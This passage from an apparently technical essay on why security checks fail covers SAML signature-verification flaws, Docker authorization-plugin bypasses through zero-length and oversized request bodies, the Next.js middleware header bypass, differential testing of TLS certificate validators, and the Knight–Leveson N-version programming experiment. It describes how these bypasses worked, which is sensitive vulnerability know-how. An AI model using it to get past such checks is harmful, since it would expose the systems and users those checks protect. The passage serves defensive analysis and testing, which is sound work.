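log_in(assertion.user_name)
```

In the first version, a forged login succeeds whenever the two functions find different assertions, which can happen even with only one parser. PentesterLab (2026) describes such a flaw in Cleo, which verified the signature on one assertion and read the user's identity from another, unsigned assertion.

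In 2026, Eric Chiang, the technical director of the company Oblique, spent a month using Anthropic's Claude Opus to examine almost every SAML implementation Chiang could find. Antipov (2026) reports in *Всего месяц работы* that the work uncovered complete login bypasses in four projects. In one of them, the PHP library LightSaml, components treated different elements as the one the signature protected. Twelve projects had ways around the signature check for less-studied messages, such as logout messages. Chiang concluded that mature libraries had become noticeably harder to bypass, while new ones repeated old mistakes, and advised developers not to write their own.

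That advice is sensible, but older software can also have serious flaws. Shibboleth, whose SAML software dates from 2003, disclosed a critical flaw on 30 November 2026. According to Shibboleth (2026), the way its software combined message processing with security features let attackers forge logins that appeared to come from any trusted identity provider. This flaw was specific to one endpoint, which the software enables by default.

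### Three remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to use one parser for everything. This removes every disagreement between two parsers, and it is easy to audit because a reviewer can search the code for a second one. The maintainer of ruby-saml left the removal of the second parser for a later major release because of compatibility. The remedy also works only within one program. A gateway and the service behind it often use different languages, and the organisation may control only one of them. Even a program with one parser can read from two places, as the Cleo flaw shows.

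A strict canonical form can work across programs. But the receiver has to reject any message it cannot convert, which may shut out legitimate senders with unusual software. Defining the form is also hard, as XML shows. Because a SAML signature sits inside the message it protects, the receiver must remove the signature, convert what is left, and arrive at exactly the text the sender hashed. SSOReady, a single sign-on company, says that neither algorithm the XML signature standard suggests works in practice, and that everyone uses a later one.

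The program also has to use the canonical form when it later reads the message, not only when it hashes it. XML comments have caused trouble because the usual canonical form leaves them out, while other code may treat them as a break in the text. A 2018 fix made ruby-saml ignore comments when reading text. In 2026, Chiang's survey found that a comment in the user's name could let an attacker into another person's account in Authentik, an open-source identity provider.

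A sender can avoid canonicalization altogether by converting the message to bytes, signing those bytes, and transmitting the same bytes alongside the signature, as SSOReady recommends. JSON Web Tokens work this way, and OpenID Connect, a newer single sign-on standard, uses them. Trail of Bits' *SAML* (2026) argues that organisations should move to OpenID Connect because researchers have known about attacks that exploit misplaced XML signatures since 2005 and implementations remain vulnerable to them. The identity provider and every application that depends on it would have to migrate.

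The third remedy is to pass the verified object onward, as in the second version of the code above. This would have prevented the Cleo flaw. In ruby-saml, the verifying function would also have needed to take the digest from the SignedInfo whose signature it had checked, because the object can't be trusted if the check was flawed. The main drawback is the redesign, since developers must find and change every place where existing code reads from the original message, and there may be many. They must also decide how to handle useful information outside the signed part, which the verified object does not contain.

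This remedy is strongest within one program, where the object can stay in memory. To send the object to another service, the program must write it out as text, and the service must parse it again. A guardrail in a gateway should forward text it has written from the checked object, because the original bytes may still be ambiguous. This helps but can still fail. In 2021, Juho Forsén of the software company Mattermost published vulnerabilities in which XML changed meaning when a program parsed it, wrote it out and parsed it again.

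Of the three, passing the verified object onward seems the best default within a program, ideally with a single parser as well. A strict canonical form matters most when data must pass between programs.

Even then, a later step can interpret a correct value too loosely. On 2 December 2026, the web publishing project Drupal disclosed a flaw in a module for SAML logins. The module can find a user's local account by looking up their e-mail address in a database. Drupal's *SAML Authentication* (2026) explains that some databases ignore accents when they compare text, so two different addresses can match and an attacker can log in as another user.

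## Docker and Next.js: checks placed in front of a service

ruby-saml ran inside the application it protected. Many organisations instead put a check in front of a service, because they cannot change the service's code or want one check to cover everything behind it. Docker's authorization plugins and the middleware of the web framework Next.js both work this way. Both failed even when the rule itself was correct. Docker sometimes withheld the part of the request that the rule was about, and Next.js could skip the check altogether.

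### How a request reaches a Docker plugin

Docker runs programs in containers, which have their own files and processes but share the host machine's kernel. A background program called the daemon creates the containers and takes instructions over HTTP. According to Docker, anyone with access to the daemon can run any command by default, including one that creates a *privileged* container, which has almost no isolation from the host.

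Suppose an organisation wants its developers to create containers, but not privileged ones. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes how a plugin can enforce this.

1. A developer's client asks the daemon to create a container. The body of the request is a JSON object with the container's settings, including whether it is privileged.
2. The daemon sends the plugin the user's name, the HTTP method, the address, the headers and the body.
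3. The plugin replies that it allows or denies the request.
4. The daemon either carries out the request or returns an error to the client.
5. Before a response goes back to the client, the daemon asks the plugin again, this time with the response included.

In the terms used earlier, the plugin is the decision point and the daemon is the enforcement point. An operator can install several plugins, and all of them must approve a request. The daemon fails closed if a plugin returns an error, but this doesn't help if the plugin receives an incomplete request and approves it.

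### A repair that later versions lost

In February 2016, the month Docker introduced the plugins, Levin's *Fix #20508* repaired a fault that corrupted large requests. After this change, the daemon decided whether to send the body roughly as follows.

```python
body = None
if is_json(request) and 0 < request.declared_length < ONE_MEGABYTE:
    body = copy_body(request)
allowed = plugin.decide(request.user, request.path, body)
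```

If a request declared a length of zero and had a body, the plugin received no body, but the daemon still acted on the full request. A plugin that looked for the "privileged" setting would not find it. Levin's note on the change already mentioned that an attacker could alter the declared length.

According to Docker's advisory, this flaw was discovered in 2018 and fixed in Docker Engine 18.09.1 in January 2019. The developers did not carry the fix into version 19.03 or later. They identified the flaw again in April 2024 and released patches on 23 July 2024 for what is now listed as CVE-2024-41110. Docker considered exploitation unlikely, and the flaw affected only users who relied on plugins, but GitHub Advisory Database's *Authz zero length regression* (2024) rates its severity at 9.9 out of 10.

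Operators could not tell from the version number alone whether an installation had the fix. Docker's ordinary 19.03 release was vulnerable, but Enterprise Edition 19.03 was not. In 2024, the developers merged the patch into eight branches, but the advisory lists fixed releases for only four lines: 23.0.15, 25.0.6, 26.1.5 and 27.1.1. An operator on 20.10 or 24.0 therefore had to move to a later line to get a fixed release.

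The patch was also incomplete. The copy that openSUSE applied replaces the condition Levin wrote in 2016, changing the lower limit on the length but keeping the upper limit on the same line. Tokarev (2026), in *One Megabyte to Root*, describes reading the patch and asking what happened to very large bodies. The daemon left any body of a megabyte or more out of its message to the plugin, wrote a warning in its own log and processed the request normally. The message had no field for "body omitted", so the plugin could not tell whether the daemon had left out the body or the request had none.

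GitHub Advisory Database's *Moby has AuthZ plugin bypass when provided oversized request bodies* (2026) calls this an incomplete fix of the 2024 flaw and credits three other finders. (Moby is the open-source project behind Docker Engine.) Docker fixed it in version 29.3.1, released on 25 March 2026. The daemon now sends JSON bodies of up to 4 MiB to the plugin and refuses requests with larger ones. Tokarev points out that the refusal matters more than the new limit, because no body is now large enough for the daemon to drop it and proceed anyway.

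| Docker Engine | Body with a declared length of zero | Body of a megabyte or more |
|---|---|---|
| 18.09.1 (January 2019) | plugin receives it | withheld |
| 19.03 to 27.1.0, without the 2024 patch | withheld | withheld |
| 27.1.1 (July 2024) | plugin receives it | withheld |
| 29.3.1 (March 2026) | plugin receives it | plugin receives it up to 4 MiB; daemon refuses anything larger |

The 2026 fix has also spread unevenly. Debian's *CVE-2026-34040* lists the 20.10 packages in two older releases as vulnerable. Mirantis Container Runtime, a commercial product built from Moby, was not affected by the 2024 flaw, but Tokarev noted in April 2026 that its latest documented release used Moby 29.2.1, which lacks the 2026 fix.

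### What a plugin still does not receive

Docker's documentation now lists the remaining gaps. The daemon forwards only JSON bodies to the plugin, although it also acts on other types. It does not send plugins any calls made through gRPC, a protocol for calling remote functions. Since version 29.2.0, released in January 2026, the daemon has accepted gRPC directly on the same socket as its HTTP interface, so a plugin that checks every HTTP request still misses the gRPC calls that arrive there.

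When a user opens an interactive session inside a container, the plugin can approve or refuse the opening request, but the daemon does not send the plugin what the user types afterwards. An organisation that wants to forbid particular commands in such a session needs a check somewhere else.

Responses have a similar limit. Tokarev warns that a response larger than 64 KB may reach the client before the plugin has checked it. According to Docker's more specific documentation, the daemon holds back most ordinary responses in full until the plugin has checked them, whatever their size, because it writes each one in a single step. The daemon sends streamed responses as it produces them, so Docker advises operators to filter those in a separate layer.

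Even with the complete body, a plugin can make the wrong decision if it interprets the body differently from the daemon. Docker warns that a plugin must decode JSON exactly as the daemon does. The two parsers in ruby-saml caused the same kind of problem.

### How Next.js skipped its middleware

Next.js is Vercel's framework for building web applications in JavaScript. Its *middleware* is code that runs before the framework selects a page. Some applications use it to redirect visitors who have no login cookie.

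Middleware can send a request to its own application. That request would normally run the middleware again, which could create an endless loop. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that Next.js prevented this with an internal header signalling that the middleware had already run. But Next.js also accepted the header on requests from outside. This flaw, CVE-2025-29927, let outsiders skip the middleware, and any authorization check it contained, by adding the header.

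Vercel's fix checked the header and removed it if the check failed. According to Vercel's *CVE-2025-30218*, the check relied on a random identifier that outsiders would not know. But Next.js attached that identifier to every request made from middleware, including requests to other companies' servers. Vercel patched this second flaw too, and rated it low in severity because an attacker would need to control one of those servers. Vercel had already planned to remove the loop protection, which newer middleware running on Node.js did not support.

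The original flaw affected applications on a company's own servers but not those on Vercel, Netlify and Cloudflare Workers, because these platforms handle routing in a separate system. Vercel says this made its own platform "incidentally invulnerable". A developer who tested the login check on Vercel and then moved the application to the company's own servers could have lost the protection without changing any code.

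Old versions also complicated the response. The researchers reported the flaw on 27 February 2025 for the 12.x versions, and Vercel gave the report low priority because those versions were old. A second message two days later said that newer versions were affected, but the engineering team did not confirm the flaw until 14 March. According to Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), versions 14.2.25 and 15.2.3 came out three to four days before the public advisory of 21 March, while 13.5.9 and 12.3.5 came out about 35 and 44 hours after it. Vercel released the later two as exceptions to its new support policy, after requests from users. *Next.js Middleware Authorization Bypass*, by DIVD, a Dutch group that reports vulnerabilities, also counts 11.x versions later than 11.1.4 as affected, and Next.js lists no patched version for them.

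### Testing the policy on every branch

A test protects a policy only if it checks what the policy requires, not just what the code already does. Levin's 2016 change included a test for the function that copies the body. The test gives the function a message twice the size limit and passes only if the function returns an empty copy and no error. It also checks that the daemon still has the complete message. Returning an error for large messages would have been safer, but it would have made this test fail.

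A test of the policy would start from what the organisation wants to prevent.

```python
for version in versions_in_use:
    for request in ways_to_ask_for_privileged_container:
        daemon = start_daemon(version, plugin=deny_privileged)
        daemon.send(request)
        assert daemon.privileged_containers() == []
```

If the list had included a zero-length case, this test would have failed on 19.03 and shown that the repair had been lost. But developers would have had to store the test outside the version branches, because a test kept only on the branch with the repair will probably be missing from a new branch that lacks the repair.

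The same test would have missed the 2026 flaw if it had included only the case reported in 2018. Its requests need to vary everything that affects whether the plugin receives the body, including body lengths just below, at and above each limit. This is because the daemon must always either send the plugin the whole body that the daemon will act on or refuse the request. The LiteLLM test described earlier checks something similar by recording what the guardrail received.

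For Next.js, the test would request a protected page without logging in, both with and without the framework's internal headers. Running it on every branch would have shown that the flaw first reported in 12.x also existed in 15.x. The test would also have to run on each kind of hosting, since it would have passed on Vercel.

Testing only the branches that a supplier supports misses the older ones that organisations often run. Debian maintains its own packages of Docker 20.10, and enough people still used Next.js 12.x for Vercel to make an exception. Operators therefore have reason to run the test on their own versions and configurations. This takes more machine time, but the policy and its expected results stay the same for every version.

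### Repeating the check inside the service

A check in front of a service must run on every request and receive the whole request. Docker always called the plugin for the affected requests but sometimes left out the body. Next.js sometimes skipped its middleware, although the middleware received the whole request when it ran.

Even then, the middleware may lack the information needed to authorize a request. A request for an invoice contains the invoice's number but usually not its owner, which the service gets only when it loads the record. The middleware could look up the owner, but that would require a second database query and a second piece of code to maintain. Vercel describes the cookie check in middleware as "optimistic" and recommends against using middleware as the only protection for a page. Datadog Security Labs likewise advises developers to repeat critical checks behind the middleware.

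Repeating the check is a form of *defence in depth*, the use of several layers so that one failure does not expose everything. It would have worked against the Next.js flaw, which endangered only applications that did not check again later. The drawback is that developers must keep two copies of the rule consistent. If a company lets auditors read its reports and a developer updates only the middleware, the page's check will still block them. The auditors' complaints will reveal that mistake. A page check that becomes too loose is worse, because the middleware will hide the mistake until a request bypasses the middleware.

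One way to limit this is to give the checks different jobs. Let S be the set of requests that the check inside the service allows, and F the set that the check in front allows. As with any checks in series, the system allows F ∩ S. If the front check allows everything that the inner check allows, and perhaps more, then

F ⊇ S, and so F ∩ S = S

The inner check then determines the result, and the front check only rejects some forbidden requests early. If a request skips the front check, the system still allows exactly S. The two copies do not have to match, which makes drift easier to detect. Any request that the front check blocks and the inner check allows is an error. The inner check has to implement the full policy, so developers should test it with the front check switched off.

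This arrangement suits a Next.js application. The middleware can check whether the visitor has logged in, and the code that loads the invoice can check whether this visitor may read it. If both places need the same detailed rule, they can call one shared function. A mistake in that function would affect both, but neither the Docker flaws nor the Next.js flaw was a mistake in the rule.

Docker's users have fewer options, because most of them will not modify the daemon. A second plugin would not have helped, since the daemon did not send the request body to any plugin. A useful second layer has to get its information some other way. Tokarev suggests a proxy in front of the daemon that blocks whole categories of request, such as creating containers, for clients that never need them. That could suit the coding agents that companies now connect to Docker, if they only have to list containers.

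Tokarev also recommends Docker's rootless mode, in which even the administrator account inside a privileged container has only an ordinary user's rights on the host. Rootless mode contains no copy of the organisation's policy, so it cannot drift from it. It would limit the damage a forbidden container could do, but would not stop one from starting.

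## TLS certificates: finding disagreements between independent validators

The tests suggested for LiteLLM and Docker require someone to write down the expected result of every case. Differential testing doesn't need this list if several teams have independently implemented the same rule. Researchers have used it to test the software that checks whether a browser has reached the genuine website, and have found serious flaws in widely used libraries.

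### One policy, many validators

When a browser opens a bank's website over HTTPS, it encrypts the connection with a protocol called TLS (formerly SSL). Encryption doesn't help if an impostor is at the other end, so the server must present a *certificate*, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. The signer is a *certificate authority* (CA). Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted *root* CAs. A root CA usually signs the certificate of an *intermediate* CA, which signs the website's own certificate, the *leaf*.

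The safety policy is to refuse any server whose leaf certificate isn't linked to a trusted root by a valid chain of signatures. RFC 5280, the internet standard for these certificates, defines what makes a chain valid. For example, every certificate must be within its validity dates, and every certificate that signs another must belong to a certificate authority (CA). A CA can also restrict the CAs below it, so a company's CA might be allowed to issue certificates only for names that end in enterprise.com.

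Browsers also follow the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of CAs and browser makers. These requirements run to 159 pages and override the RFCs in places, according to *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict* (Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2025).

Many libraries implement the policy, including OpenSSL, GnuTLS, Mozilla's NSS and Go's standard library, but they are less independent than they look. Trail of Bits' *We build X.509 chains so you don’t have to* (2024) explains that users complain when certificates that work with OpenSSL fail in other libraries, so those libraries' developers often bend the rules to accept the certificates.

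### How differential testing works

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company DIGITAL tested C compilers. A generator writes many test programs, and a script runs each one through several compilers and compares the results. When the results differ, another script shortens the test program, and a person decides which compiler is wrong. People look only at the few disagreements among perhaps millions of tests.

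The generator has to produce inputs that test the later stages of the compiler. Random characters exercise very little of its code because the compiler rejects them almost immediately. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of input, from random characters through grammatically correct programs to programs that resemble real ones. Grammatically correct programs were enough to reveal a compiler that rejected the valid expression 1==1==1.

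A generated program might be 500 or 600 lines long, with only a few lines causing the disagreement. The reduction step removes the rest.

```python
def reduce(case):
    for smaller in simplifications(case):
        if compilers_disagree(smaller):
            return reduce(smaller)
    return case
```

McKeeman's team used 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1. This typically produced a program of a few lines, though it could take more than 10,000 compilations. Yang, Chen and colleagues later used a generator called Csmith to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*). Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs.

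### Certificates made from parts of other certificates

Random bytes almost never form a certificate that a library can read, and ordinary certificates do not exercise the rarely used rules. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) avoided both problems by recombining parts of real certificates. The researchers collected 243,246 certificates by scanning the internet. Their generator then built each "frankencert" in five steps.

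1. It created a new key and copied the issuer's name from the certificate above, because the libraries would not otherwise follow the chain.
2. It took every other basic field from a randomly chosen certificate, with a new choice for each field.
3. It added up to ten extensions, the optional parts of a certificate that hold most of the restrictions. Rare values were as likely as common ones.
4. For 5% of the extensions, it flipped the "critical" flag. A library must reject a certificate that has a critical extension it does not recognise.
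5. It signed the result, so the signature was always valid.

The generator also replaced some extension values with random data and arranged up to three frankencerts in a chain under a root that all the libraries trusted.

Brubaker and colleagues ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through eight libraries. They had planned to include a ninth, cryptlib, but it did not verify chains. A batch of 200 took 25 seconds, so the whole run would have taken their three computers about four days.

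The researchers grouped the frankencerts by how each library responded and found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement. After reading the source code, they traced these to 15 causes. There were far fewer causes than patterns because one frankencert can trigger several flaws at once, so three flaws in three different libraries can produce seven patterns.

The table shows four of the disagreements. The two remaining libraries, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle, rejected all four chains.

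| Chain | OpenSSL | PolarSSL | GnuTLS | CyaSSL | MatrixSSL | NSS | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate certificate in the old version 1 format | reject | reject | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| CA had no authority over the server's name | reject | reject | accept | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Leaf not authorised for TLS connections | reject | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject | reject |
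| CA's certificate used as a leaf, under a CA that may issue only leaves | reject | reject | accept | reject | accept | reject | accept |

Version 1 certificates have no field that shows whether the holder is a CA. GnuTLS was meant to accept them only as roots the user already trusted. Two flags controlled this, and the code cleared one without setting the other, so GnuTLS accepted version 1 certificates anywhere in the chain. If an application trusted a version 1 root, anyone with a version 1 website certificate from that root could issue fake certificates for any other website. None of the real certificates in the collection would have triggered the flaw, and GnuTLS's own test suite contained only version 3 certificates.

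The second row matters when an attacker takes over a company's CA. Restricting the CA to the company's own domain should limit the damage, but three of the libraries would let the attacker impersonate any site. In the third row, someone who stole a company's key for signing software could also impersonate its servers.

GnuTLS once checked what a certificate was for, but its developers removed the checks after complaints from people whose certificates had the wrong settings. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on such complaints to expose mistakes, but here the complaints led the developers to make the library less safe.

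Brubaker and colleagues also compared the reasons for rejection, which exposed a flaw that comparing verdicts alone would have missed. When a certificate was both expired and self-signed, Safari and Chrome on Linux reported only that it had expired. Many users click through that warning because it usually means an administrator forgot to renew the certificate, so they could have connected to an impostor.

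### Deciding which validator is wrong

A disagreement shows that two programs apply different rules, but not which program is right. One option is to trust the majority. McKeeman suggested measuring a compiler's quality by how often it disagreed with other compilers, and leaving its authors to "either fix the bugs or prove the majority wrong".

In the last row of the table, the majority was wrong. The browsers and six of the eight libraries rejected the chain, although RFC 5280 explicitly permits it. Only GnuTLS implemented this part of the standard correctly. MatrixSSL also accepted the chain, but only because it ignored limits on chain length. If GnuTLS's developers had followed the majority, they would have broken correct code.

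Sometimes libraries disagree because the standard leaves the choice to the developer, and none of them is wrong. For example, a certificate can contain an identifier for its issuer's key, and the libraries treated mismatched identifiers differently. Brubaker and colleagues considered this difference harmless.

The test setup can also cause a disagreement. Lin and colleagues could not tell Chrome directly what time to assume, so they set the computer's clock. The clock had moved on by the time Chrome read it, which changed the result for certificates tested at the exact moment of expiry. They had found an exception to the claim, argued by Brubaker and colleagues, that differential testing has no false positives because every disagreement reflects a real difference between the programs.

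All this takes a lot of people's time, and McKeeman found that developers with a backlog of customer complaints did not welcome a machine that added to it. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare told the group, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman concluded that the method suits software that already has few known errors and is pointless unless the developers want the results.

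### From disagreements to a conformance suite

Once someone has settled a disagreement, the input and the right answer can go into a conformance suite so that nobody has to settle it again. The security company Trail of Bits built such a suite, x509-limbo, while helping to write a new validator for Python's cryptography library. The team wrote the suite first and ran it on existing validators, which revealed differences in Go, OpenSSL and two validators written in Rust. The team used these results to decide where its own validator could safely relax a rule.

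Trail of Bits' *x509-limbo* keeps all its cases in one JSON file that a program in any language can read. Each case contains the certificates, the expected result, and details such as the time and server name to assume. The suite also includes tests from BetterTLS, an earlier project on name restrictions and chain building. Lin and colleagues counted 9,741 cases in 2025.

Go's developers now run x509-limbo as part of Go's tests. The test file, Go (2026), lists 52 known differences from the expected results. Go accepts 48 chains that the suite expects it to reject, and rejects 4 that it should accept. The developers give a reason for each difference or link to an open issue.

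| Case | Expected | Go | Developers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA certificate with an empty name | reject | accepts | marked "to do" |
| Serial number too long | reject | accepts | rejecting these broke private systems, so the developers reversed the change |
| Weak RSA key in the leaf | reject | accepts | Go does not enforce the CA/Browser Forum's rules on key strength |
| Chain within its length limit only if self-issued certificates do not count | accept | rejects | counting them is safer |
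| Time a fraction of a second after expiry | accept | rejects | neither interpretation is clearly right |

Only eight of the 52 entries are marked "to do". Most of the others are deliberate decisions, so the list also documents how Go's policy differs from the written one. An organisation with the same guardrail in several languages could keep a similar list for each copy. A good test would check that every difference is listed and that every listed difference still exists.

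```python
for case in suite:
    result = validate(case)
    if case.id in known_differences:
        assert result != case.expected  # otherwise delete the entry
    else:
        assert result == case.expected
```

Go's test fails if a new difference appears, but it does not check that the listed differences still exist. If the developers fix a listed difference and forget to delete its entry, the test will still pass if the mistake comes back.

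The suite's correct answers depend on which rules apply. Its public-web cases require a validator to reject any CA certificate used as a leaf. Python's cryptography library does so, according to Debian's copy of the library's test file, *test_limbo.py*. Go accepts such certificates because some people use a self-signed CA certificate as their only one. The six libraries that rejected these certificates in 2014 were wrong under RFC 5280, but they gave the answer that the suite now requires for the public web.

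A few of the expected results are debatable even under one set of rules. In two cases, the chain complies with the standard, but the suite expects rejection because some validators stop when checking the names would take too much work. Go can check these names without trouble and accepts the chains. In a third such case, Go rejects the chain for an unrelated reason, so it passes the test without demonstrating the behavior the test was meant to check.

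The share of cases a validator passes is also a poor measure of its quality. When Lin and colleagues ran 5,286 of the cases, Chrome accepted 544, Firefox 571 and OpenSSL 582. A program that rejected every certificate would therefore agree with Chrome on about 90% of the cases. This concern is realistic because ARMOR, an earlier research validator built for high assurance, rejected every root certificate in the suite.

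### Errors that comparison misses

Comparing validators does not reveal a mistake they all share, such as the one both e-mail checks made with the cc field. Three of Go's 52 differences concern whether an extension has the right "critical" flag, and Go's developers note that none of the other validators tested with x509-limbo reject these chains either. Comparing the validators with each other would therefore have missed the issue, which came to light because the suite's expected results came from the written rules.

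Lin and colleagues checked Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL against 20 written requirements and found more shared departures. The three satisfied 8, 10 and 11 requirements respectively. None of them enforces the web rule that a leaf certificate must list server authentication among its purposes. Some of these departures are deliberate, but comparing the validators with each other would not reveal shared departures whether or not they are deliberate. The Knight–Leveson experiment examined how often separately written programs share a mistake.

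A program that researchers have proved correct can serve as a better reference, an approach the policy engine Cedar also uses. Lin and colleagues built a validator called Verdict and proved that it finds a valid chain whenever one exists. They gave Verdict OpenSSL's rules and compared the two on 10,627,993 chains from public certificate logs. OpenSSL wrongly rejected seven chains because it stopped searching when the first root it tried lacked an identifier, although another valid chain was available. The proof covers the search for chains, but people still have to write the rules correctly.

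A comparison can also find only the disagreements that its inputs trigger. The numbers of those 10.6 million real chains that Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL accepted differed by at most 83. On the 5,286 cases from x509-limbo, the numbers differed by up to 38, which is about 900 times as large a share of the chains tested. Two guardrails could likewise agree on months of ordinary traffic and still enforce different policies.

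Generated inputs also have gaps. All the frankencerts followed the grammar for certificates, so they did not expose a flaw in GnuTLS that only malformed certificates triggered. Csmith eventually stopped finding bugs in the versions of two major compilers then in use, but other techniques later found many more. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler. A long run without disagreements may therefore mean only that the generator needs changing.

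McKeeman recommended using each reported bug as a template for many similar tests. This practice could have led Docker's developers from the zero-length request to the one-megabyte limit. The frankencert technique could be adapted to guardrails. For the e-mail rule in the first section, a generator could recombine the recipient fields of real messages to produce lists of addresses and unusual uses of cc.

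Language models offer another way to find inputs. In 2026, an OpenAI Codex agent identified a flaw in the validator that Trail of Bits had helped to write for Python, and the company's engineers reviewed the finding, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69249* (2026). The validator treated repeated copies of an intermediate certificate as new candidates, so its work grew exponentially with the number of copies. Comparing verdicts could easily miss this flaw, because the copies affect how long validation takes, not which chains are valid. The frankencert generator would probably have missed it too, because it made each certificate from scratch. A test for the flaw would need repeated certificates and a time limit. McKeeman's system already had a time limit, in effect, because it recorded a compiler stuck in an endless loop as a failure.

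## The Knight–Leveson experiment and its 2026 repetition with coding agents

N-version programming does not expose mistakes that the versions share, and neither does comparing certificate validators. The consequences are worse in N-version programming, because a vote settles each disagreement before anyone investigates it.

By the early 1980s, engineers were using separately written programs in safety-critical systems. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. The Swedish railways turned signals red around Gothenburg whenever two programs disagreed. The usual analysis of this technique, N-version programming, assumed that versions fail independently. Under that assumption, if three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, a majority fails on only about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental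 Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large experiment designed to test this assumption.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 points representing radar echoes. It evaluated 15 conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points formed a triangle larger than a given area, and combined the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of these values differed from a reference program's.

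Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before giving it to the students because an earlier project using the same problem had run into ambiguities. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by e-mail. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs, which Knight and Leveson considered equivalent to about twenty years of use.

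The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Independent programs also fail together occasionally, so the question is how often. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' failure rates. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are

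P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With the published failure counts, P is about 0.000127, so a million inputs should produce about 127 coincident failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that recalculates the result, also gets 127. Knight and Leveson measured the gap between the observed number K and the expected number nP in standard deviations:

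z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

They obtained a z of 100.51, which corresponds to an expected number of about 126. The small discrepancy does not change the conclusion, since any z above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at their chosen level.

Some pairs of programs were much further from independence than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

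### Mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This would work with exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers to six significant digits, and the cosines of clearly different angles, such as 0.0004 and 0.0005 radians, can both round to 1.00000. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but mostly on different inputs. It made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

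Another fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is 180 degrees if the other two lie in opposite directions from it, and zero if they lie in the same direction. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures back to the code and found that apparently unrelated errors also tended to cause failures on the same inputs. It concluded that some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution at once.

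### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment had not followed a proper N-version process. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They argued that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also pointed to their own experiment with six flight-control programs, in which identical faults were rare.

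In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than any the critics had published. The flight-control experiment had counted identical faults but not tested whether failures were independent. Its specification ran to 64 pages because it included algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on the study team, had also rejected independence.

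The reply is convincing about independence, but the critics had a point about process, because good programs rarely fail at all and so rarely fail together. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later flight-control experiment with a stricter process and much heavier testing, after which 11 of 12 programs had no known faults.

Knight and Leveson found that voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% of inputs for single programs to about 0.004% for groups of three. But they concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of such a system by assuming that its programs fail independently, especially where lives depend on it.

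One critic objected that a vote produces a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors, because a voter can detect when all the answers differ. That may help when the output is a number. But a guardrail that can only allow or block has just one wrong answer for each request, so any two versions that fail on the same request give the same wrong answer.

### Why isolation does not produce independence

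Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that coincident failures do not require any contact between the programmers. Let d(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a version fails on x if someone picks it at random from all the versions that programmers might write. Now pick two versions independently. For a given x, both fail with probability d(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system will meet gives

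P(one version fails) = E[d]

P(both fail) = E[d²] = E[d]² + Var(d)

The last step is the definition of variance. If failures were independent, the result would be E[d]² alone. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only when all inputs are equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, versions from completely isolated teams will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This is an average over many pairs, and a particular pair may still do better.

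In all three cases in the next table, a single version fails on 1,000 inputs in a million. A majority of three versions fails on x with probability 3d(x)² − 2d(x)³.

| Where the difficulty lies | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, d = 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 1% of inputs, d = 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| 0.125% of inputs, d = 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,120 |

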